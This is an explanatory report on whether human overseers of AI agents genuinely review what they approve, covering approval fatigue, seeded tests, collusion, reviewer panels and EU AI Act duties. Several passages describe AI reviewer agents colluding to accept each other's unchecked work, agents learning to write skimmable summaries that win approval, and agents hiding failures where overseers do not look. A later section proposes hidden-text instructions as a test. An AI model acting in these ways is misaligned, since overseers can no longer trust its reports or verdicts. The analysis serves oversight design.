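Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The company has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without interruption, but that doesn't make the figures wrong, and with this many testers the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer would, or than Dana has from a bad payment. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't distinguish a few people being careful every time from everyone being careful occasionally.

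Fatigue also may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start, which would account for some of the difference.

Data from ordinary use suggest that people don't treat all approvals alike. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that they read the plans, though not that they catch 39% of the bad ones, since a user may reject a plan just because she prefers another approach. Dana's few large payments a week are more like plans than like a stream of routine commands, so she may well do better than the testers did.

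### Why attention decays

People who have to approve too many things stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem usually called approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to people's tendency to make routine decisions quickly and by habit. Catching a rare fault takes slower, more deliberate thinking, and people don't easily switch to it in the middle of a task. When an agent is nearly always right, little prompts them to switch.

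Over months, the overseer may also lose the ability to judge. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. As a machine becomes able to do more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when it fails. If the purchasing agent has matched every invoice to its order for a year, Dana may no longer remember what a bad match looks like. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

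Mitchell and colleagues suspect that agents could make this worse. If a developer trains an agent to treat approvals as success, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Tired reviewers would approve more of those, which would reinforce the habit. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from related research in a position paper and did not measure it.

Many users stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes this to prompts that are too frequent and too uninformative, with some users facing hundreds in a session. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading such behaviour as confidence in the agent and concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue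 or a need to keep moving.

But people who pay attention also miss things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded where 36 participants looked and what they did during programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which are faults that cause no visible failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing the defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence that was in front of them. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a reviewer may also seem ineffective because the interface hid the evidence. So Dana may miss a planted fault even if she spent ten minutes honestly checking the invoice.

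### How airports test their screeners

Airports have used hidden test cases for years, in a system called threat image projection. While a security screener is checking bags, the system occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into an X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat and immediately learns whether it was a test. The system records the screener's hit rate, the share of planted threats found. Under European rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set threshold needs extra training.

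In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system had put a planted threat in 2.9% of bags. To check whether scores on these tests predicted detection of real threats, the team compared them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of those items. A screener whose score on the planted images was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Scores on planted threats therefore predict performance on real ones, but they overstate it because the planted images were easier on average.

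However, airport results vary widely. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a study in which baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of the targets. A hit rate depends on how hard the tests are.

Tests might also improve attention, because planting targets makes them less rare, and people are more likely to miss rare targets than common ones. In a laboratory version of baggage screening, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. In a simulated camera surveillance task reported by Carnegie Mellon University, people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent.

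The improvement may come partly from people saying "yes" more often, rather than from better discrimination. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked volunteers to search noisy images for faint targets, which stood in for tumours. Planting extra targets raised the share of images with one from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic experiment, volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, because they had become readier to say "yes". They could tell images with a target from images without one only about as well as before. The groups were small and included no radiologists. Chen and Howe also cite two studies, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who check for cervical cancer, in which short bursts of frequent targets did improve discrimination.

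Airport screeners don't show the steep decline that Anthropic reported. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) studied 1,482 screeners. They found that hit rates fell during a session, and faster when bags came quickly, but both effects were small compared with the differences between individuals. Screeners change position after about 20 minutes, know that tests are coming and are told immediately when they miss one. Dana's company could copy these practices, but nobody has shown that they would work as well for invoices.

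### How many tests would Dana have to fail?

Suppose an honest reviewer catches a share p of planted faults, and that her results on different tests are independent. Her chance of missing n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A regulator might treat Dana as a suspected rubber stamp once this chance falls below 5%. The required number of misses is then the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05. The last column of the table assumes that Dana sees three invoices a week and that one in ten is a test.

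| Faults that an honest reviewer catches | Misses in a row needed | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 7 weeks |
| 13.6%, the testers' average | 21 | 70 weeks |
| 5%, the testers after 50 prompts | 59 | nearly 4 years |

Hidden tests soon reveal a rubber stamp if honest reviewers do well on them. But Dana could approve everything unread for more than a year before her record looked worse than an honest reviewer's if honest reviewers are as poor as the testers. Airports use about one test in 34, and at that rate she would take more than four and a half years to get through 21 tests.

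The two-miss rule also produces false accusations when a regulator applies it widely. If 10 of 1,000 overseers never read anything and the other 990 catch 80% of faults, then after two tests each, the rule would flag all 10 rubber stamps and about 40 honest reviewers who missed both faults by bad luck. Only one in five of the people flagged would be guilty. A regulator could reasonably respond with more tests, but would need better evidence to impose a penalty.

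Ranking individual reviewers takes far more data. Psychologists measure the reliability of a test score as the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences between them and not chance. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁).

Buser and colleagues confirmed that it fits airport data. At first, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. A reliability of 0.9, which is desirable when someone's job depends on the result, took 357 images. Four years later it would have taken 728, because nearly all the screeners were then scoring so high that their scores barely differed. None of them saw that many in the six months over which the airport usually assessed them. With one test about every three weeks, Dana would never come close to that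 number.

The company could pool test results across its overseers. A hundred tests spread over fifty finance officers would show fairly well whether officers at this company usually read what they approve. But the results would provide very little evidence about Dana, and even less about the €40,000 payment that the regulator is asking about.

### Rejecting everything

Dana could pass every test described so far by rejecting every invoice. Her company would soon complain, but she could instead reject a random third of them and catch about a third of the planted faults without reading any. The regulator therefore also needs her false-alarm rate, the share of sound invoices she rejects.

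A reviewer can reject a faulty item (a hit), approve it (a miss), reject a sound item (a false alarm) or approve a sound item. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out these four outcomes for baggage screening. Let H be the share of faulty invoices that Dana rejects and F the share of sound invoices she rejects. If she rejects at random, or always, or never, H = F. Only a difference between H and F shows that her verdicts depend on the invoice.

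Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for its testers. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at the same rate, H − F was about 11 percentage points overall and only 2 points after 50 prompts. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from different people doing different work, but it suggests that a rejection late in a session carried hardly any information.

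An approval from a reviewer who misses most faults is weak evidence that an invoice is sound. Suppose one invoice in 100 is faulty. If Dana catches 13.6% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 3% of the others, 0.89% of the invoices she approves are still faulty, only slightly less than the 1% before her review. If she catches 80% of the faulty ones, the share falls to 0.21%.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) offers a way to measure both rates. It tests AI agents on office tasks and includes "safe twins", harmless versions of the tests. According to the paper, these show whether a model avoids a violation through judgement or by refusing to act. Dana's queue could contain similar pairs of invoices. The two invoices in a pair would arrive several weeks apart and have the same supplier and amount, but one would have the wrong account number. She gets a pair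 right if she rejects the faulty invoice and approves its twin.

Someone who rejects each invoice at random with probability r gets a pair right with probability r(1 − r), which is at most 1/4. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults and has a false-alarm rate of 3% gets a pair right 78% of the time. Suppose the regulator plants ten pairs and requires at least six correct. The good reviewer passes about 95% of the time, and someone who rejects at random passes at most 2% of the time. In the terms used earlier for proofs, α is about 5% and β is at most 2%.

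A reviewer as weak as the average tester would almost never pass, even if she read every invoice. The ten pairs separate good review from everything else, but they can't distinguish poor honest review from no review. For many purposes that is fine, since neither protects anyone. But a regulator who accuses Dana of producing a false record has to tell the two apart.

### Tests that nobody recognises

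All these calculations assume that Dana treats a test like any other invoice. If she can spot the tests, she can read those and approve the rest unread.

Airport screeners can sometimes recognize test images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 test images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems appeared in 65% of the images where the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it projected one into a bag. The team warns that screeners might end up looking for the flaws instead of weapons. Repeated images can also give a test away. Buser and colleagues can't say how much of the rise in scores over four years came from skill and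 how much from screeners having seen the same images before.

Dana could recognise a planted invoice because the supplier has no history, or because faults always turn up at the end of the month. The purchasing agent must not recognise it either, since it might warn Dana or present the payment more carefully than usual. The agent might also notice the wrong account number in the normal course of its work and refuse to propose the payment, in which case Dana would never see the test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, which they call "canaries", but also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures there.

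Effect binding makes realistic tests harder to run. In Anthropic's study, somebody replaced the text of the prompt. The approval designs described earlier are meant to prevent this by having the gateway build the card from the payment it will execute. A test therefore has to be a real payment request. If Dana approves it, she has validly signed a fraudulent payment, and somebody then has to stop it. If the company is responsible for stopping it, the company knows which invoices are tests and, if it is colluding, can tell her. The bank would be a better choice, but the company's staff may still notice an invoice without a matching order.

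The regulator could run a covert test by asking a real supplier to send a real invoice with a mistake in it, much as airports send people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. This avoids most of the problems with made-up cases, because neither the agent nor the company has anything artificial to detect. Covert tests take more work to arrange, so the regulator would run fewer of them.

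Tests that an overseer can't recognise still can't catch her if she sells a single approval. Suppose Dana reads every invoice carefully and rejects every planted fault, but has agreed with one supplier to pass its padded invoice on the 14th. Her score will be excellent, and she doesn't need to recognise the tests because she can recognise the invoice she was paid to approve. Seeded tests measure whether she generally pays attention. They can predict her verdict on a real faulty invoice only if she has no private way to tell that invoice from the tests.

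### Passing with an AI's help

An overseer who reads nothing can also pass the tests by having an AI read for her. The difference between the 13.6% and 89% in Anthropic's study shows how much she would gain. A tester who had secretly forwarded each prompt to the classifier and copied its verdict would have looked like one of the most careful people in the study. A regulator who rewards high scores on seeded tests therefore also rewards overseers for handing their work to an AI.

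The helper does need the right documents. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts based on companies' financial statements and could look up one line of a statement at a time. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The study used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and checking invoices is a different task. But Dana has the contract and the order on her screen and could give the chatbot both.

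Many people already hand over this kind of review openly. Everyone who leaves Claude Code on its default setting does so, and in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Undisclosed reliance is harder to measure. Heil's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* describes another Anthropic study, where experts took the AI's choice 86% of the time and only 15% mentioned the AI when they explained their decisions. The experts might have chosen the same option on their own, so their agreement doesn't prove they depended on the AI. But if these proportions are typical, Dana would seldom mention the chatbot when asked for her reasons, even if she weren't trying to hide it.

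The regulator could check whether a machine is writing the reviewer's comments by hiding an instruction in the invoice file, in text that a person can't see, to use an unusual word in the comment. If the word appears, a machine probably wrote the comment. Survey attention checks, such as an instruction to tick the third box, are less useful here because they are designed to catch people who don't read the text. A language model does read it, so it should pass them easily.

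This works only when Dana gives the whole file to a model that follows the hidden instruction. If she types the amount and supplier into the chatbot, the hidden text never reaches it. Attackers also use hidden instructions to hijack agents, so developers train their models to ignore them. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. Those attacks asked for harmful actions, and a model might still follow a harmless request to include an odd word. The word's absence would prove nothing, though, and Dana may approve the file without writing a comment.

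A planted invoice tests Dana's own reviewing if she works in the supervised room from the previous section, with no device and no connection. At €65 per visit, ten pairs would take twenty visits and cost about €1,300. But the results would only show how she reviews in that room, with an attendant outside. She may work quite differently at her own desk with a chatbot open in another window.

### If the verdicts are good, does it matter who reached them?

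Suppose Dana has pasted every invoice into a chatbot for a year and her record is excellent. It isn't obvious that anyone should object, because an overseer is usually there to stop bad payments, and her chatbot does that better than most people. In Anthropic's study, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116. A rule that made Dana check the invoices herself would, on those numbers, allow nearly eight times as many mistakes in order to make her record reflect her own work.

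Adding a human check to auto mode wouldn't have helped much either, because testers tended to miss the same commands it did. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 17 if they had done as well on those as on the other commands.

This is a good argument for using AI to catch errors, and a regulator who cares only about errors should accept it. Even for catching errors, though, the argument has limits. People can do better than these testers did, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier then in use let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. It also describes switching to auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

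In most of those misses, the classifier usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a request to tidy a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the change's history. Dana's verdict also involves consent. A model can check an account number against a contract, but whether to spend €40,000 on this supplier is partly the company's choice, and the company appointed Dana to make it. A chatbot can only guess what she would say on that part of the verdict.

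Accountability is separate from accuracy. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the regulator will want to know why Dana approved it, and she will have only the chatbot's reasons to give. A manager can take responsibility for checks she didn't carry out, such as when she signs accounts her staff prepared, because everyone knows who did what. When Dana delegates in secret, nobody has tested the model she uses, nobody knows which documents it saw, and it may be a different version next month. Her record of good verdicts is then evidence about the chatbot, which the regulator doesn't know she uses.

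Independence also matters because two checks catch more faults when they don't share blind spots. Suppose the purchasing agent's own check and the overseer's check each miss 11% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, about 1.2% of faults get past both. If the overseer is secretly the same model with the same blind spots, as many as 11% can, and a forged invoice that deceives the agent will probably deceive the overseer too. Seeded tests may not reveal this, because they contain only the faults that somebody thought to plant. The helper may also answer to the wrong person. For example, a chatbot that the company supplies could judge every test case correctly but have instructions to pass one particular supplier.

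To help keep an overseer independent, Mitchell and colleagues suggest choosing one who doesn't benefit from the output she approves and having her record her own view before she sees the machine's. Both measures are useful if Dana is honest, and the second leaves a record of where she and the machine disagreed. But if she is colluding, she can ask her own chatbot first and enter its answer as her view.

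Most of the difficulty comes from what the record claims. "Dana reviewed the payment" is false if a model read the invoice instead, however good its verdict. "A tested model checked the payment, and Dana authorised it" could be true, and the regulator could test the model directly with thousands of planted invoices, at almost no cost and without tiring anyone. Where a law or contract requires a person's own judgement, the second claim won't be enough, and the regulator will still have to test Dana a few invoices at a time.

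## Can liability and independent reviewers deter collusion?

A regulator who can't prove that Dana read an invoice can still try to make lying about it too risky. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper behind a 1986 article, describes an organisation with a boss, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the worker makes parts, and the supervisor inspects a sample and tells the boss how many are faulty. If the supervisor and worker can't make side deals, the boss can pay the supervisor a fixed salary. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, so the boss gets an honest report at little cost.

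In this example, the report becomes worthless if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, however much the boss pays for it. The result is less extreme if the boss later sees an independent sign of quality and can base the supervisor's pay on it. Tirole also expects most secret rewards to be favours rather than cash, because a payment is evidence of a deal. For instance, a defence contractor may hire the official who used to supervise it and say it wanted the official's talent.

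### The price of Dana's approval

The simplest calculation comes from the economics of crime. Let B be the bribe, p the chance that Dana is caught, and L what she loses if she is. If she cares only about money, she colludes when

B > p·L.

Suppose a supplier pads its €40,000 invoice by €8,000 and offers Dana €2,000 to approve it. If caught, she would lose €50,000 in fines and wages. With a 2% chance of being caught, her expected loss is €1,000, so she takes the bribe. The regulator could deter her by raising the chance of detection to 4% or her loss if caught to €100,000. But the supplier could then offer up to the full €8,000, and deterring that would take a 16% chance of detection if her loss stayed at €50,000.

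The regulator may also punish honest overseers by mistake, with some probability q. Only the extra risk from colluding deters Dana, so the formula should use p − q instead of p. If the regulator catches 4% of colluders but punishes 1% of honest overseers, her expected extra loss from colluding is €1,500, and the €2,000 bribe is again worth taking.

Repetition makes detection far more likely. If each false approval carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of being caught at least once in 100 approvals is

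1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

This deters Dana less than it seems to, because the bribes add up too. If she continues until she is caught or reaches 100 approvals, she can expect to collect about 43 bribes, worth €87,000, against an expected loss of €43,000. The ratio is two to one, as it was for a single approval, because each new approval brings the same bribe and the same expected loss.

Repetition does deter her if the penalty grows with the number of offences. If anyone who is caught must also repay every earlier bribe, Dana has more to lose each time, and after 25 bribes the next one is no longer worth the risk. The 87% also depends on the risks being independent, which they aren't if an auditor never looks at this supplier and so misses every invoice.

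The best way to raise p depends on what the bribe is for. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport what she found from paying her to stop looking. Seeded tests make it riskier to stop looking, but they do little to deter a reviewer who checks carefully and sells one approval.

An accomplice can reveal either kind. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes leniency programmes, which offer immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission, which fined the other members €2.93 billion. If Dana and the supplier had a similar offer, each would have to worry that the other might confess first.

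These calculations change when Dana's employer orders the collusion. To the regulator, Dana is the supervisor and the company is the worker she is watching, but the company also pays her salary. It can threaten to fire her, so it doesn't need to offer a secret reward. She will collude whenever the company is more likely to fire her for refusing than the regulator is to catch her, if she would lose the same job either way.

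### Making a key costly to lend

Another way to increase L is to tie Dana's key to something she values. Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor proposed this for films, software and other digital content in *Digital Signets* (1996). To pass the content on, a customer must either reveal something sensitive, such as a credit card number, or send about as much data as the seller did.

*An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) applied the idea to digital credentials. In earlier designs, sharing a credential also revealed a valuable outside key, such as the key to the user's bank account. Because not everyone has such a key, the paper added all-or-nothing sharing, in which lending one credential gives away all of the user's others. Roughly, each of the user's secret keys is encrypted with another in a closed loop, so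 anyone who has one key can recover the rest.

Dana would hesitate to give a colleague her approval key if it also opened her bank account. But she could keep the key and respond to the terminal's prompts for him, or lend it through an encumbering program, so this deterrent has the same gap as protocols that leak keys. Linking the key to her account would also let anyone who stole it take her savings.

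The company could also appoint an overseer with little to lose. In an earlier system by Lysyanskaya et al., an authority registers each user's valuable key. They note that a dishonest authority could admit users who have "nothing to lose in the outside world". If Dana's employer controlled registration, it could enrol an overseer with an empty bank account.

Designers must also allow for ordinary needs, such as signing from a second laptop while travelling. In *Self-Delegation with Controlled Propagation*, Goldreich, Pfitzmann and Rivest designed schemes in which a user can pass rights to her own temporary keys but can't safely pass them to other people.

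Personhood credentials, which are digital certificates showing that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who it is, raise the problem on a larger scale. *Personhood credentials* (2024) warns that secret lending could lead to "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to AI systems. It recommends that credentials expire or require holders to prove their identity again periodically, and that services limit how often each credential can be used. Similar limits on Dana's key would stop a borrower from approving thousands of payments, but almost any such limit would still allow a single payment of €40,000.

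Idena, a blockchain that tried to give each person exactly one account, shows how people respond to such rules. From 2019, its users had to solve puzzles at a fixed time every one to three weeks, and bots couldn't solve them well enough to create fake accounts. Idena also locked up 20% of each user's rewards as a deposit. Anyone who sold an account's secret key could still use their own copy to withdraw the deposit, which cancelled the account, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

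Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, found that this did discourage sales, but "puppeteers" rented people instead. They got access to participants' keys and, at best, paid the participants to keep showing up for the puzzles. The rewards were only $2 to $14 per session. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%.

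Regular checks didn't prevent this because the real person came back for each one. The puppeteers also didn't need trusted hardware to control a borrowed key. Ohlhaver and colleagues observed that buying people's time seemed to be the preferred method, and perhaps the easier one.

### People who rented out their identities

American courts have dealt with a similar trade. North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at US companies by posing as Americans, and some Americans help them for money. The company sends a laptop to the helper's home, and the helper installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad.

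The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* gives figures for three men who lent their identities:

| | Earned at least | Ordered to forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Audricus Phagnasay | $3,450 | $681,926 |
| Jason Salazar | $4,500 | $409,876 |
| Alexander Travis | $51,397 | $193,265 |

Travis, a soldier at the time, was also sentenced to 12 months in prison. The three forfeitures add up to the roughly $1.28 million the companies had paid in salaries, most of which went abroad.

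Phagnasay's forfeiture was almost 200 times his earnings. If he had known this in advance and cared only about money, taking part would have made sense only if he thought his chance of being caught was below about 0.5%. He probably didn't make this calculation. The men lent their identities between 2019 and 2022 and pleaded guilty in November 2025, so the punishment was also years away.

A penalty can't deter people who don't know about it, and another man, Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, may not have expected any punishment. According to Fortune, he told an FBI agent that his contact had said he could "legally" make money this way. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* says that 13 companies paid over $970,000 for work others did in his name, and he was sentenced to 15 months in prison.

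Vong passed one company's check by showing his real driving licence and passport in a video interview. According to the Justice Department, Travis and Salazar went to drug tests on behalf of the foreign workers. The identity checks worked, since the right person appeared, but somebody else then did the job. Dana could pass a face check and hand over the review in the same way.

Long prison sentences haven't stopped people from hosting laptop farms. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that Christina Chapman got 102 months for a scheme involving more than 300 companies. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that more than a year later, in September 2026, officers raided over 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. These cases can't show how likely a host is to be caught, because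 they leave out hosts who weren't caught.

### Three reviewers instead of one

A regulator could make bribery harder by having several people review each payment. Suppose it keeps a large pool of qualified reviewers from different organisations, draws k of them at random, and requires all of them to approve. If a share f of the pool is corrupt, the chance of drawing only corrupt reviewers is about fᵏ. For f = 0.2 and k = 3, that chance is about 0.8%.

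Requiring everyone to agree also blocks more honest payments. The last column assumes that each honest reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of sound invoices:

| Reviewers | All are corrupt | An honest panel blocks a sound invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 14% |

A majority vote would block fewer sound invoices, but with three reviewers, the chance of a corrupt majority is about 10%, much higher than the chance that all three are corrupt. Reviewers may also be careless. Three people as inattentive as Anthropic's average tester would together catch only about 36% of faults, even if their mistakes were independent.

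The company must not learn the reviewers' names before they decide. If each reviewer will approve the padded invoice for a €2,000 bribe, bribing three costs €6,000 and leaves the supplier €2,000 of its €8,000 surplus. Bribing five would cost €10,000, which is more than the surplus. The company must not control the draw either, because it could redraw until every reviewer on the panel was corrupt, which would take 125 draws on average.

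All of this depends on the reviewers being independent. If the deployer appoints and pays all three, it can put pressure on all three at once. Suppose the company does this for one payment in ten, and that 20% of reviewers are corrupt otherwise. The chance that all k approve a bad payment for corrupt reasons is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ᵏ.

With three reviewers this is 10.7%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 10%. A regulator would gain far more by choosing and paying the reviewers itself than by asking the company for two more.

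Tirole also gives a reason to change reviewers often. People who work together for a long time can return each other's favours, so short relationships make collusion harder. He suggests this partly explains why organisations use outside consultants and move officials between posts. But the outsiders may need supervision too, and a reviewer who moves on every few months learns less about the business.

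### When the reviewers are AI models

AI reviewers would be a cheap way to fill a large panel, and nobody could bribe them with money, but they can learn to approve each other's work without checking it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using a game that Shi and colleagues designed. Over ten rounds, two AI agents each complete a task and then review the other's work. They may accept the work only after reading its complete log, but the log is too long to send, so the rules require them to reject.

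The agents get points when their verdict matches whether the work was correct. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the work was correct about 87% of the time. With 10 points for each matching verdict, accepting unread work earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule and rejects such work is therefore usually told it was wrong. In the earlier study by Shi and colleagues, agents began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

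Luo and colleagues then trained one model with rewards based on whether it had received the log, so that it no longer gained by guessing correctly. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69%.

Removing the reward may not stop collusion once it has become a habit. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) told pairs of agents that rewards had stopped. They still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model. A 10-point penalty for accepting without the log had no significant effect. Replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding when there were no rewards, but the remaining agent kept accepting unverified work. When the rewards continued, collusion usually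 returned, even if the replacement was a different model.

Erasing both agents' memory did end the collusion, as did letting them send complete logs. With complete logs, colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work. A company using AI reviewers should therefore give them all the documents and start each review without memory of earlier ones.

Dana gets much the same feedback as these agents. If 99 of every 100 invoices are sound, she can approve them all unread and be right 99% of the time. She will seldom face a penalty that applies only when a payment turns out to be bad. Penalising approval without review would be better, but no program can check whether Dana read an invoice, although one can check whether a log reached an AI agent.

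### Signing under penalty

Some laws try to solve this by making people personally answerable for what they sign. Since 2002, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act has required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports, which includes stating that they have reviewed them. Certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine if done knowingly, or up to 20 years and $5 million if done wilfully.

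Executives can't check every transaction in a large company, so many ask the managers below them to sign similar statements. This can improve the accounts by making someone responsible for each part, but each person who signs may just be relying on the one below. The effect of the certifications is hard to separate from that of the stricter audits and the new regulator for auditors, which the same law introduced.

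Prosecutors must also prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy said he knew nothing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. If ignorance is a defence, the threat of prison may give some signers a reason not to check whether what they sign is true.

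Mortgage "robo-signing" shows that a severe penalty can fail to deter false statements when nobody checks them. In many US states, a lender could repossess a home only with a sworn statement from someone who had personally verified the debt. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or about one for every minute of full-time work, without verifying the facts in them.

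A false sworn statement is a crime, but most homeowners didn't contest their cases, so almost nobody questioned the signers. The practice came to light when homeowners' lawyers questioned Stephan under oath. Employees at another firm, DocX, signed documents with other people's names, including that of their colleague Linda Green. DocX's founder, Lorraine Brown, was sentenced to five years in prison in 2013. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement over robo-signing and other abuses.

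Dana's false approvals are also likely to go unnoticed unless somebody has a reason to challenge them. A supplier that gets paid won't complain, and neither will a company that ordered the approval. The regulator could question a random sample of overseers under oath soon after they approve a payment. This wouldn't reliably expose a well-prepared liar, but she would have to keep one more lie consistent, and she would have another chance to confess.

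Heavier penalties can also fall on the wrong person. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in automated systems, the nearest human often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

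If Dana gets 300 requests a day and her manager scolds her for delays, fining her €50,000 won't give her time to read them. The fine costs her employer nothing, and the company may prefer to keep her as a signer because she will take the blame. To deter the company, the regulator has to penalise it too, particularly for workloads that make honest review impossible.

Personal liability can still help. If Dana's manager tells her to approve a payment unread, she can answer that she might go to prison for it. But she can safely say so only if the company can't fire her for it.

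## What do laws and arms-control proposals require, and can compliance be checked?

The EU's AI Act offers overseers some of that protection. It extends the EU's whistleblower rules, which forbid employers from retaliating, to people who report breaches of the Act. This helps Dana if she reports an order to approve everything, but not necessarily if she only refuses to obey it.

But the Act's oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists the main areas where a system can be high-risk, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Paying a supplier's invoice isn't among them, so Dana's purchasing agent is probably exempt. If her company also used an AI system to screen job applicants for her department, and she had to confirm each rejection, the Act would cover that system.

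### What the AI Act asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online copy of that provision, requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, follow the provider's instructions, and monitor the system.

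Most of these requirements concern what an overseer is able to do, not what she does in a particular case. Dana's company could buy a well-designed system, train her thoroughly and give her full authority to overrule it, and she could still confirm every rejection without reading the applications. A duty to read each one would have to come from elsewhere, most likely the provider's instructions.

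The rules on evidence don't fill this gap. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but for most systems it doesn't list a person's approval among those events. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If Dana confirms a rejection on 10 January and no other rule or purpose requires a longer period, the company may be able to delete the log on 10 July.

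The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and the log must identify them. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there.

The two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The second person therefore adds little protection if the deployer is colluding, as is true of any panel the deployer appoints.

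The duties relate to the five claims as follows:

| Duty | Claims it relates to | Evidence the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system for oversight (Article 14) | Lets the overseer see the true action and examine it | Technical documentation |
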